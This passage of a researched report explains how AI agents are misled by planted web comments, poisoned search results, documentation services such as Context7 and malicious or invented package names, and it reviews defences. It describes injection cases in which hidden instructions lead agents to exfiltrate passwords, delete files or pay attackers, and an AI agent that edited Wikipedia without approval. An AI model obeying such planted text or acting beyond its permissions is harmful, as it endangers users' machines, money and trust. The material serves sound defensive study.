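Several features of the experiment may have made the attack look easier than it is. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, and picked the pages that the agents had retrieved most often. In the main test, they put the planted sentence directly into the search extract, whereas a real attacker cannot choose which part of a page a search engine will show. They did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. However, they also placed the text last, where an agent that cuts off long pages is most likely to miss it, and this may have made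 the attack look harder. A real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment to the top of a thread.

### Planted instructions across the web

Explicit traces of strangers trying to steer agents are uncommon, which is surprising if agents are this easy to steer. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in the public archive Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. Site operators had planted 80.6% of them, often in technical headers that visitors don't see, and third parties such as job advertisers had supplied 17.6%. Users had planted the remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages.

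Many of the operators were defending their sites. They told AI systems not to train on the text, or to include an odd phrase in their output that would reveal them as AI. In the researchers' summarising test, the models obeyed such instructions in only 1.6% of runs. The smallest models obeyed in 4.2% of runs, and the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, in 0.6%.

These results make commands that strangers plant in comments look like a minor threat for now, but they have little bearing on false recommendations. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of planted commands, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions. The sentences that Zhang and colleagues used contain no such phrases, so the search would have missed them all. Common Crawl also covers social media poorly, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

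The count does show that planted text can stay up for a long time when nobody has a reason to remove it. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction at that time. Most of these instructions were the site operators' own, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a stranger's comment would last.

### A documentation service that passed on instructions

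Context7 gives coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor current documentation for software libraries, so that they do not rely on the model's training data. Agents call it as a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Its software has had more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

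Anyone can register a library on Context7 and write "Custom Rules" for it, which are tips to help agents understand the documentation. Researchers at the security firm Noma Labs found that Context7 delivered these rules to agents exactly as submitted, alongside the documentation. In their demonstration, which they called ContextCrush, a library's rules led an agent to look for files containing passwords, send the contents to the attacker and delete files from the developer's machine. Upstash, the company that runs Context7, learned of the flaw on 18 February 2026 and five days later deployed a fix that included filtering the rules. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

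Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), lists a medium score of 6.4 out of 10 from the security firm VulnCheck. One reason for a moderate view is that the attacker could write only in their own entry, not in the documentation of a popular library, so they had to wait for an agent to look up theirs.

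A comment under a manual could make that happen. If the stranger in the web-shop example persuades the agent that the substitute is the better package, the agent would naturally look up how to use it. It would then read whatever the substitute's owner had written, through a service that the developer had installed and approved. The comment only has to get the agent to consider the package, because the agent would then act on the owner's entry.

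In *Quality and Safety in Context7*, Shannon, an engineer at the company, explains the service's safeguards. Software screens submissions twice for planted instructions. Each library also gets a trust score, which for code repositories depends on factors such as the age of the owner's account, its followers and its projects' stars from other users. Noma Labs warns that people can manipulate such signals. A library can also earn a check mark on the website if its owner claims it. The mark confirms who controls the entry, but an attacker who registers a library is its owner and can therefore claim it.

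### AI agents as contributors

The contributor may itself be an AI agent. In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia blocked an account called TomWikiAssist for running an unapproved bot. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the agent behind the account had been told to edit the encyclopedia, but chose its own subjects and made changes without a person's approval. The agent said it had been editing for weeks. It wrote articles on subjects including Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two methods for controlling AI systems, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

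The agent said its edits were accurate and cited real sources, but even accurate edits can be a problem for a wiki. Editors can keep up with one another's changes because writing usually takes longer than checking, whereas an agent can write faster than editors can check. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed a stricter rule, said an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors approved the rule 40 to 2 later that month. It bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles, but lets editors accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing after checking them.

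A ban on model-written text gives editors a reason to remove it once they recognise it. But the ban does not help readers identify which existing paragraphs a model wrote, and an operator who wants to deceive will not disclose the bot in its username.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, also uses a model as its reviewer. The model, Grok, both proposes edits and decides which to accept. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* found that Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The review does screen out some of Grok's own suggestions, but it is likely to miss whatever the same model missed when making them. An outsider who learns what kinds of edits Grok accepts can also get past the only reviewer.

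### Lists of approved domains

The simplest precaution is to let an agent read only sites on an approved list, which works well against attackers who run their own sites. Site operators wrote four-fifths of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, and such instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on others. A short list of well-known sites would exclude most of these operators.

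A list of approved domains does much less against contributors, because approving a domain also lets in whatever outsiders write there. Approving a code-hosting site lets in every project on it, including any whose README file sends the agent elsewhere for the installation. A list may even help attackers by showing them where to post, if many developers approve the same few sites.

Approving smaller units of content helps. Context7 lets developers choose which libraries their agents may look up, so a team can approve the dozen it uses and exclude a stranger's new entry. Srivastava's approved copy of a runbook is narrower still, covering one version of one page. Narrower approvals make the list more work to maintain, and an agent restricted to approved libraries cannot help a developer choose a new one.

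### Blocking user content

The opposite approach is to allow the web but block platforms where users post content. To measure the drawbacks, Zhang and colleagues reran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with eight platforms blocked: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

| Co-STORM, average per question | No blocking | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
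| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent worked with fewer pages and did not search more to replace the blocked ones. The quality score still fell by only 0.04 points, so blocking appears to have almost no downside.

The researchers doubt that the score captures the loss. Another language model produced the score by grading each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Such grades mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes, and a fluent report based on ten sources reads much like one based on twelve. The diversity measure compares the meaning of the sources and captures little of what sets forum posts apart, such as first-hand accounts in informal language.

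None of the four criteria measures accuracy. A report on cancelling an internet contract could score well even if it repeated the provider's official instructions and left out customers' reports that those instructions did not work. An average over 176 questions also hides any harm concentrated in a few of them. Blocking may do no harm on most questions but a lot on the few where users know something that no official page mentions. The test covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves about half as many pages per question, so it would have fewer left to use after blocking.

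The blocklist's benefit is also smaller than it first appears, because its eight domains host only part of what users write. With no attack under way, STORM's report on cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, twice cited the provider's own customer forum. Customers can post there, but the forum is not on the blocklist. Because the list misses such sites, the 17% to 23% share of user-generated content is probably an undercount.

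An agent could instead keep these pages and screen each text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors that measure how predictable a text's wording is, which can catch the garbled text some older attacks produce. The best detector scored 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted sentences were more fluent than real comments, so a filter that discarded awkward writing would have removed real comments and kept the planted ones. The researchers calculated that having a language model judge every user-written result would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not test how well such a judge would do.

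Neither list would have stopped the comment about the substitute package. The developer would approve the database manual's domain because the agent needs the manual, and nobody would put an official manual on a list of user-generated sites. The harness would have to treat the two parts of the page differently to exclude the comment and keep the maintainers' instructions.

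## Search rank as a sign of reliability

The agent in the web-shop example picked the database manual from a list of search results, so a search engine had already selected and ordered the pages the agent saw. A high rank means that the engine estimated the page to be a good match for the query, based on the words on the page, the links that point to it and many other signals of relevance and popularity. The engine does not check whether the page's statements are true.

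People rely heavily on search rank. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) cites an earlier finding that 98.8% of users click on results in the first ten positions. Clicking on a result doesn't mean believing it, but anyone who wants to mislead searchers has to get into those positions.

### Links as votes

Google began with a method called PageRank, which is still one of its many signals. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, describe it as a measure of a page's "citation importance". Each link to a page counts as a vote for it, and votes from important pages count for more. In the form that Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, use, where *N* is the total number of pages:

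PageRank of a page = 0.15 ÷ *N* + 0.85 × the sum, over all pages that link to it, of (the linking page's PageRank ÷ the number of pages it links to)

Brin and Page explain the idea with an imaginary surfer who clicks random links and sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With the numbers above, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there.

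Suppose the web has only four pages: the database manual, the usual package's page, the substitute's page and a tutorial. The manual and the usual package link to each other, and the tutorial links to both. The substitute links to the manual, but nothing links to the substitute or the tutorial. The manual then scores 0.47, the usual package 0.45, and the other two 0.04 each.

The substitute's owner could set up ten new pages that all link to the substitute, an arrangement known as a link farm. This would raise its score to 0.10. A single link in a comment under the manual would do far more. The manual would then link to two pages, so half of the score it passes on would go to the substitute:

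0.15 ÷ 4 + 0.85 × 0.47 ÷ 2 = 0.24

The usual package would fall to 0.25, almost level with the substitute. The formula treats the stranger's link like the maintainers' link because it counts links by page, regardless of who wrote them.

Brin and Page argue that a page with only one link from somewhere like Yahoo's homepage is generally worth a look, since Yahoo would probably not link to a bad page. That was a reasonable inference when a homepage's owners chose its links, but not when visitors could add their own. Google also indexed the words of each link as a description of the page it pointed to, so a stranger who posted a link could both raise a page's rank and describe it favorably.

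### Trust from hand-checked sites

Brin and Page mention a variation in which the bored surfer jumps only to a chosen page or group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". Gyöngyi and colleagues built TrustRank on the same idea. A person checks a small set of seed sites, and the 0.15 in the formula goes only to the good ones. All trust starts at these good seeds and spreads along links.

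Trust decays as it spreads, for two reasons. Each step passes on only 85% of it, because a page several links away from a seed is less likely to be good. Each page also divides what it passes on among its links, because people tend to choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them. (EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, applies a similar calculation to users' ratings of one another.)

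In the four-page example, with the manual as the only seed, the two methods give these scores:

| Links to the substitute | Substitute, PageRank | Usual package, PageRank | Substitute, TrustRank | Usual package, TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 |
| From ten fake pages | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.46 |
| From one comment under the manual | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

TrustRank makes the link farm useless, because no trust from the manual reaches the fake pages. But the link in the comment now gives the substitute as much trust as the maintainers' own link gives the usual package.

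Gyöngyi and colleagues knew of this weakness. TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and they name unmoderated message boards as an exception. Another exception is the "honey pot", a spam site that offers something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, so that honest people link to it. In their seven-page example, a spam page with a link from a good seed scores 0.13, above a good page with 0.12.

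They tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. After examining 1,250 candidates by hand, they kept 178 as seeds. An identifiable authority, such as a university, company or government body, had to control each seed's contents. They then ranked all the sites by PageRank and by TrustRank, divided each ranking into 20 groups and checked a sample. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none.

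This is good evidence that TrustRank can demote spammers' own sites, but weaker evidence that it works for sites where outsiders write. The researchers left 22 hosts of personal web pages out of the sample because each had too many uncontrolled editors for the whole site to be called good or bad. Choosing seeds strictly also protects only the first step, since a well-run university site may link to a forum where anyone can post.

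### Reputable sites that sold pills

A university can also lose control of its own pages. In 2011, the first result in a search for the drug Cialis was a computer science laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, but the link led to a shop selling generic pills. Four of the top six results had .edu addresses. WYSO (2011), a public radio station, reported that hackers favoured .edu and .gov sites because they ranked at the top of Google and people generally trusted them.

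In this method, called search redirection, attackers broke into a well-ranked site and made it respond differently to different visitors. The search engine's crawler received the original page plus links the attackers wanted to promote. The site sent people who arrived from a drug search to an online pharmacy. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the normal page, so the owner could easily miss the problem.

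Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day over about nine months and checked up to 64 results for each. The first six months produced 137,354 different addresses:

| Type of result | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Hacked site that redirected to a pharmacy | 32.4% |
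| Non-redirecting page on one of the hacked domains | 21.4% |
| Blog or forum with drug advertisements posted by users | 30.1% |
| Illicit pharmacy | 3.2% |
| Health information | 1.3% |
| Legitimate pharmacy | 0.01% |
| Unclassified | 11.6% |

The blog and forum spam is the closest match to the comment on the manual page, because the spammers only had to post on sites that accepted contributions. The researchers identified these pages from their addresses alone and suspected that many existed to supply links to hacked sites rather than to attract readers. Such spam fell from 355 addresses per query for the rarest searches to 105 for the most popular, while hacked sites appeared about equally often in both.

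Attacks lasted longer on sites with good reputations. The median hacked site kept appearing in the results and redirecting visitors for 47 days, but the median for .edu sites was 113 days. On a PageRank scale from 0 to 9, the median was 17 days for sites ranked 0 and 153 days for sites ranked 7 or more. Part of this gap comes from the measurement method, because the researchers stopped counting when a site dropped out of the results, which happens less readily to a high-ranking site.

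The 2014 study followed the same trade until September 2013. Of about 1.6 million search results from the study's last three years, 38.8% actively redirected to another site, and this share peaked at nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results. A change to Google's ranking in February 2011 lowered the share of redirecting results by about two percentage points, but the share then rose by more than 15 points between April and June. Redirects were the largest group of results not only for people searching for illegal drugs but also for innocent queries, such as those about a drug's side effects.

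Other measurements suggest that such attacks needed only modest resources. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analyzed an attack that used more than 5,000 domains to spread malicious software and drew over 81,000 visits. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that manipulated search results and found it small and stable compared with networks that send spam email.

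All of these studies observed manipulation of live search results. But they are more than a decade old, and the largest focused on drug searches, where a successful attack earned money directly. They do not show how often a search for software documentation leads to a planted page today.

### Withholding the host's vote

Site owners can ask search engines not to count links that visitors post when ranking the linked pages. In 2005, Google introduced nofollow, an attribute that sites add to a link's code for this purpose. Many blogging systems add it automatically to links in comments, and Wikipedia adds it to external links. In 2019, Google introduced a more specific attribute, ugc, for links in user-generated content. It now treats both as hints that it may ignore.

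If the database manual marked the stranger's link this way and search engines respected the mark, the substitute's scores in the example would return to 0.04 and 0. But the comment itself would stay on a page with a score of 0.47, and the manual's high rank would keep bringing agents to it. The attribute therefore does nothing against someone who just wants agents to read a comment on a page that already ranks well.

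Google's second response, a policy adopted in 2024, applies to whole pages. It prohibits site reputation abuse, which means publishing third-party pages on an established site to exploit that site's ranking. A typical case is a news site that, for profit, lets an outside company run a coupon section under its name. Google can demote or remove such pages even when the host has helped to produce them. However, the policy makes an exception for forums and comment sections, where strangers can post.

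The limited evidence suggests that most agents receive none of these marks. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied search agents that received each result as an address, a title, a snippet and sometimes the text of the page, with no field for the contributor or link attributes. Converting a page to Markdown also removes link attributes, because a standard Markdown link has no place for them.

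An agent that reads the original HTML could look for links marked ugc and treat the text around them as a visitor's. This would be a simple way to estimate where the maintainers' text ends, but it would miss any comment without a link, including one that only names a package.

### Writing for AI answers

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimisation. Generative engine optimisation is the equivalent for AI-written answers, and aims to make a system retrieve, use or cite a page. Zhang and colleagues summarise research that found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can all affect whether a source appears in an answer. A company can add made-up figures to its page as easily as accurate ones.

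Some of this optimisation is openly hostile. In preference manipulation, an attacker writes a page so that a model favours the attacker's product over competing products. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr demonstrated this against commercial AI search engines and plugins.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such pages change a recommendation. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched a stored copy of real Google results in which the researchers had replaced one or three of the ten entries with invented pages promoting a particular product or service. On average, the models recommended the promoted product or service in 13.4% of final answers, with rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

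A single page posing as the work of an institution succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Several planted results that agreed with one another usually did better. Hiding text in a page's code worked poorly, though hidden false evidence succeeded in 18.2% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 2.3% for hidden commands.

In another test on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers moved the planted results between the top, middle and bottom of the list, and position made no significant difference. This suggests that rank matters mainly because it determines which pages reach the model. If so, an attacker would need to get into the first ten results but would gain little by climbing from eighth place to first. The finding may not apply to agents such as Claude Code, which see only titles and addresses before choosing which pages to open. The models in the experiment did not have to choose, because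 they received page text or a snippet for every result.

A prompt warning to examine sources critically and compare them lowered the attack's success rate for all three models that received it, but Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the planted product in 24.6% of cases. OpenClaw's standard harness raised the success rate of the fake institutional page by 31.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it for the other two models. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused this.

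Their smallest test is the closest to the web-shop example. They asked two models to recommend an add-on for OpenClaw in ten scenarios, after planting three results promoting one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios without the planted results, so its caution would have blocked legitimate add-ons too.

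These figures apply only when the attacker's pages already appear in the search results, because the researchers put the pages there themselves. On the real web, getting pages to rank may be the hardest part of the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that it is difficult enough to support an industry worth more than $80 billion a year. An attacker can avoid most of this work by adding a comment to a page that already ranks.

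### Planted pages on the live web

Attackers have begun to combine search poisoning with instructions for AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm found on the live web. Mascellino (2026) covered them for Infosecurity Magazine on 6 July.

In the first campaign, a site posed as documentation for a Python software library and used many keywords to attract searches about installing it. The page contained instructions, invisible to human visitors, for agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The same information appeared in the structured data that sites provide to help search engines interpret a page. Ten of the attacker's projects on the code-hosting site GitHub linked to similar pages, so the attacker also benefited from GitHub's reputation.

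Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the site in a closed environment with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but no real money moved in the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. The campaign was real, but nobody has shown that it took money from an agent's user.

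The site's high rank is also less impressive because Zscaler's example is a search for the fake library's own name, which few other pages would mention. Outranking the documentation of a popular library would be much harder. An agent would first need a reason to search for the fake name, which a comment or a link in a GitHub project could provide.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain exploited a similar gap in a harmless demonstration on the live web. He published a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, drawing on an 11-year-old Reddit joke that nobody had written to deceive an AI system.

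In August 2025, the *Washington Post* described a man who searched for a cruise line's customer-service number, called a false one shown in Google's AI Overview and gave his card details to an impostor. An AI agent with permission to make payments could make the same mistake without a person seeing the number first.

The second campaign Zscaler studied imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source and rank it first. Of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as legitimate when shown it with other pages but without the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown it alone. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Comparing a page with the official one therefore seems to be a strong defence, but an agent that doesn't know the official address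 will usually look for it with a search engine.

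## Package registries and inherited dependencies

Once the agent in the web-shop example has chosen a package, it runs an install command. A package manager then looks up the package's name in a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and downloads the files stored under that name. Because installing a package puts a stranger's code on the developer's machine, a malicious package can do harm by itself, unlike a false comment, which is harmless unless somebody acts on it.

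### What a registry guarantees

A registry guarantees that a package name leads to whatever the accounts controlling it have uploaded. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) described how little npm required of these accounts. To publish a package, a developer signed up and ran one command in a folder that contained a short description file. Whoever published under a name first became its maintainer and could release new versions and appoint other maintainers. The package did not have to match any public code repository, so it could differ from the code that people had inspected on GitHub. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can still publish on npm and PyPI, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

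The guarantee does not cover whether a package's name is the one the developer meant or whether its code is safe. PyPI does prohibit certain names, npm lets an organisation own a prefix that nobody else can use, and both remove malware once they learn of it. But an agent may install a new malicious package before the registry learns of the problem.

A package can do a lot of damage because JavaScript lets each one do whatever the whole application can do, which on a server usually includes reading files and using the network. Until recently, npm also ran a package's install scripts automatically, before the developer had used the package. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but they run with the user's full privileges, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026).

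In July 2026, npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Another package manager, pnpm, made the same change in January 2025. This gives developers time to inspect a package after downloading it, but the package's code still runs when the application first loads it.

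### Misspelled, duplicated and invented names

Typosquatting means registering a name that resembles a popular package's name and waiting for someone to confuse the two. Such mistakes are common. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that an obsolete Python package called sklearn gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who want scikit-learn. The sklearn package is harmless and warns its users of the mistake.

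Dependency confusion is an attack on companies that keep private packages on their own servers. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry and gives it a higher version number, a package manager that checks both may install the public one. In 2021 the researcher Birsan used this method to get code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies.

A newer method, slopsquatting, exploits language models' tendency to name packages that do not exist. An attacker finds out which names a model tends to invent, registers a package under one of them, and waits for the model to suggest it to someone else.

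In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using models from 2023 and 2024. Invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% of those by open models. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and later checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The rates of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 in between. The best open models have caught up with commercial ones, but commercial models have hardly improved. Several of the five models tested now have successors.

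Smaller models that run on a developer's own computer may invent package names more often. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 21.7% of the package names from such models as invented. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, mostly as lookalikes or low-quality packages, so about 11% of all the names did not exist there.

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models at once, although some cannot be registered because an organisation owns the prefix or PyPI prohibits them.

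So far, few people seem to be registering invented names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which created a natural experiment. In that time, somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold increase. At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, while others may have come from researchers reserving names. More worryingly, the models still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware in the past.

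These rates come from models that answered a programming question in a single response without looking anything up, whereas an agent can first read the project's files and search the registry. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, without naming it in the project's documentation. All seven models identified the right package name in every run, but a less famous package would be a harder test.

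### Packages that bring other packages

When the agent installs the usual package, it also installs that package's dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. Zimmermann and colleagues call these the package's implicitly trusted packages. Its implicitly trusted maintainers are the accounts with publishing rights to at least one of them.

Suppose the usual package needs packages A and B, which both need package C. Installing it means trusting three other packages. If two people maintain A and a third maintains both B and C, the installation also means trusting three more people, none of whom the developer chose.

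In data up to April 2018, the average npm package brought in 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* still cited both figures in November 2026. Two papers from 2025 give newer counts for packages. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner) examined popular npm packages and popular GitHub projects that use npm, and *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat) compared ten registries.

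| Study | What it examined | Other packages installed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | npm packages, to 2018 | 79 |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 popular npm packages, 2022–23 | About 71 |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 popular GitHub projects, 2022–23 | About 408 |
| Arafat | 50 popular npm packages, including their development tools | 84 |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, and averages hide how uneven the numbers are. Half of the packages that He and colleagues examined had 11 or fewer indirect dependencies, meaning packages that are installed only because another package needs them. The web shop is an application, so the third row, with a median of 150, is a better guide to it.

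Unlike the comment under the manual, each of these packages comes with a recommendation. The maintainers of the usual package chose A and B, and the maintainers of A and B chose C. But they usually approve a range of versions, including future releases they have not seen. Christianson and Harbison objected to this situation, in which one party can add to the things another trusts without the other's knowledge.

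More maintainers mean more risk because any one of them can let an attacker in. If each of 39 accounts independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hijacked in a given year, the probability of at least one hijacking would be about 4%. Some accounts matter far more than others. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 of npm's more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts.

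Ordinary mistakes also spread through dependencies. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.08 million npm packages and found that 232,836 of them (21.6%) had known security flaws somewhere in their dependencies. These flaws came from only 1,083 packages. Known flaws are often hard to exploit, so the 21.6% figure is a better measure of how far flaws spread than of how dangerous they are.

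Developers can "pin" a dependency by accepting only one exact version of it. Hao He and colleagues simulated every project in their sample pinning all its direct dependencies. The average number of places where a malicious update could automatically enter fell only from 432 to 428, because projects do not control which versions their dependencies accept. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning could increase exposure.

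A lock file, which records the exact version of every package in an application, gives more protection. However, it doesn't cover a package that the agent is adding for the first time. The package manager normally installs that package's own dependencies in the newest versions its maintainers allow.

### Agents told only to set up a project

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents notice attacks on installation during routine work. They built small Python projects and planted one problem in each, usually in the setup instructions or the list of dependencies. Without mentioning security, they then asked agents to read the files, install all the dependencies and check that the main module loaded. An attacker could plant the same problems in a popular project by proposing a documentation change, without adding any malicious code.

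The researchers require three properties of every installed package:

- **Authentic:** it comes from a source that the developer trusts.
- **Intended:** its name is the one the developer needs.
- **Safe:** the requested version has no known, unpatched security flaw.

The tests covered twelve scenarios in June 2026, on nine pairings of a harness and a model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and Cursor chose a model automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

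An agent caught an attack if it avoided or reported it before installing the package. A warning after installation counted as a miss, because the package's code might already have run. The table combines the results of all nine pairings, each tested on every scenario 10 or 30 times. One scenario has two rows, one for each kind of address tested.

| Problem in the project | Property it breaks | Runs in which agents caught it |
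|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters in the project's configuration file | Intended | 100% |
| Two files that disagree about a name | Intended | 100% |
| Error message that suggests installing a package | Intended | 100% |
| Obvious misspelling in the README | Intended | 99% |
| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | Intended | 87% |
| Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | Intended | 80% |
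| Extra source that also offers a fake newer version of a public package | Authentic | 61% |
| List of 377 misspelled names | Intended | 49% |
| Untrusted source at a public web address | Authentic | 33% |
| Build file that redirects installation to another source | Authentic | 33% |
| Untrusted source hidden in the list of dependencies | Authentic | 28% |
| Untrusted source on the developer's own machine | Authentic | 19% |
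| Version with a known security flaw | Safe | 0% |

The agents were good at spotting bad package names but poor at spotting bad package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that this difference comes from training data. Security advisories often list misspelled names, whereas many companies legitimately tell their developers to add a second package source. They did not test this explanation.

The averages also hide large differences between pairings. Cursor installed the plausible variant of a name in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 never did so in either harness. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack in every run except the flawed versions, which it always installed.

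All nine pairings refused to install a package recommended in an error message, yet most accepted an untrusted source named in the project's own files. The agents seem to trust those files but not program output, although an outsider may have written either.

### The same model in another harness

Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source on the developer's own machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs with the same files in Copilot CLI. When the source was at a public web address, Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, catching the attack in all 10 runs, compared with none of 10 in Claude Code.

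Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a checkpoint in Claude Code before each command, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's standing instructions. These explanations are less certain than the results, because swapping one harness for the other changes many things at once. No human was present to approve commands during the runs, so the checkpoint cannot have helped by giving a person time to object.

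The first comparison also used the scenario in which installing is easiest to defend. Developers often run a package source on their own machines, so the researchers left this scenario out of a later test. Opus could still detect the attack. When it refused, it had downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it collected passwords and access keys.

### Security prompts and a fixed check

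The researchers next added security advice to the request. On the three Codex models, detection of the source hidden in the list of dependencies rose from 0% without advice to 33% with a general reminder, 87% with advice to verify names and sources, and 93% with a detailed rule about sources. None of these prompts helped with a version that had a known flaw, but a prompt about flawed versions raised Sonnet 4.6's detection from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. The models could evidently do each check, but they did it only when the prompt mentioned that kind of problem.

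Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package from the untrusted local source in all 10 runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, the model identified the package every time, but too late to prevent harm.

Bagmar and Saraf therefore wrote a deterministic check, meaning a program that applies fixed rules instead of asking a model. It intercepts each install command before it runs and blocks it if any of seven tests fails:

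1. The name is not suspiciously close to a popular package's name.
2. The package exists on PyPI.
3. Its first release is at least 30 days old.
4. It comes from a source on an approved list.
5. The project's list of dependencies does not add another source.
6. The command does not switch to a different configuration file.
7. The version has no known flaw that a later version fixes.

Unlike a prompt, the program runs all seven tests every time, whatever the model is doing. It caught the problem in 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed the one in which an error message suggested the package, because the package existed on PyPI and the install command didn't show where the suggestion came from. The models caught that attack in every run, so the two defences complement each other. The name and source tests wrongly flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most-downloaded packages.

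The score is high partly because the researchers tested the program on the attacks they had designed it to catch. The program covers only certain install commands, and an attacker who knew its rules could look for a way around them.

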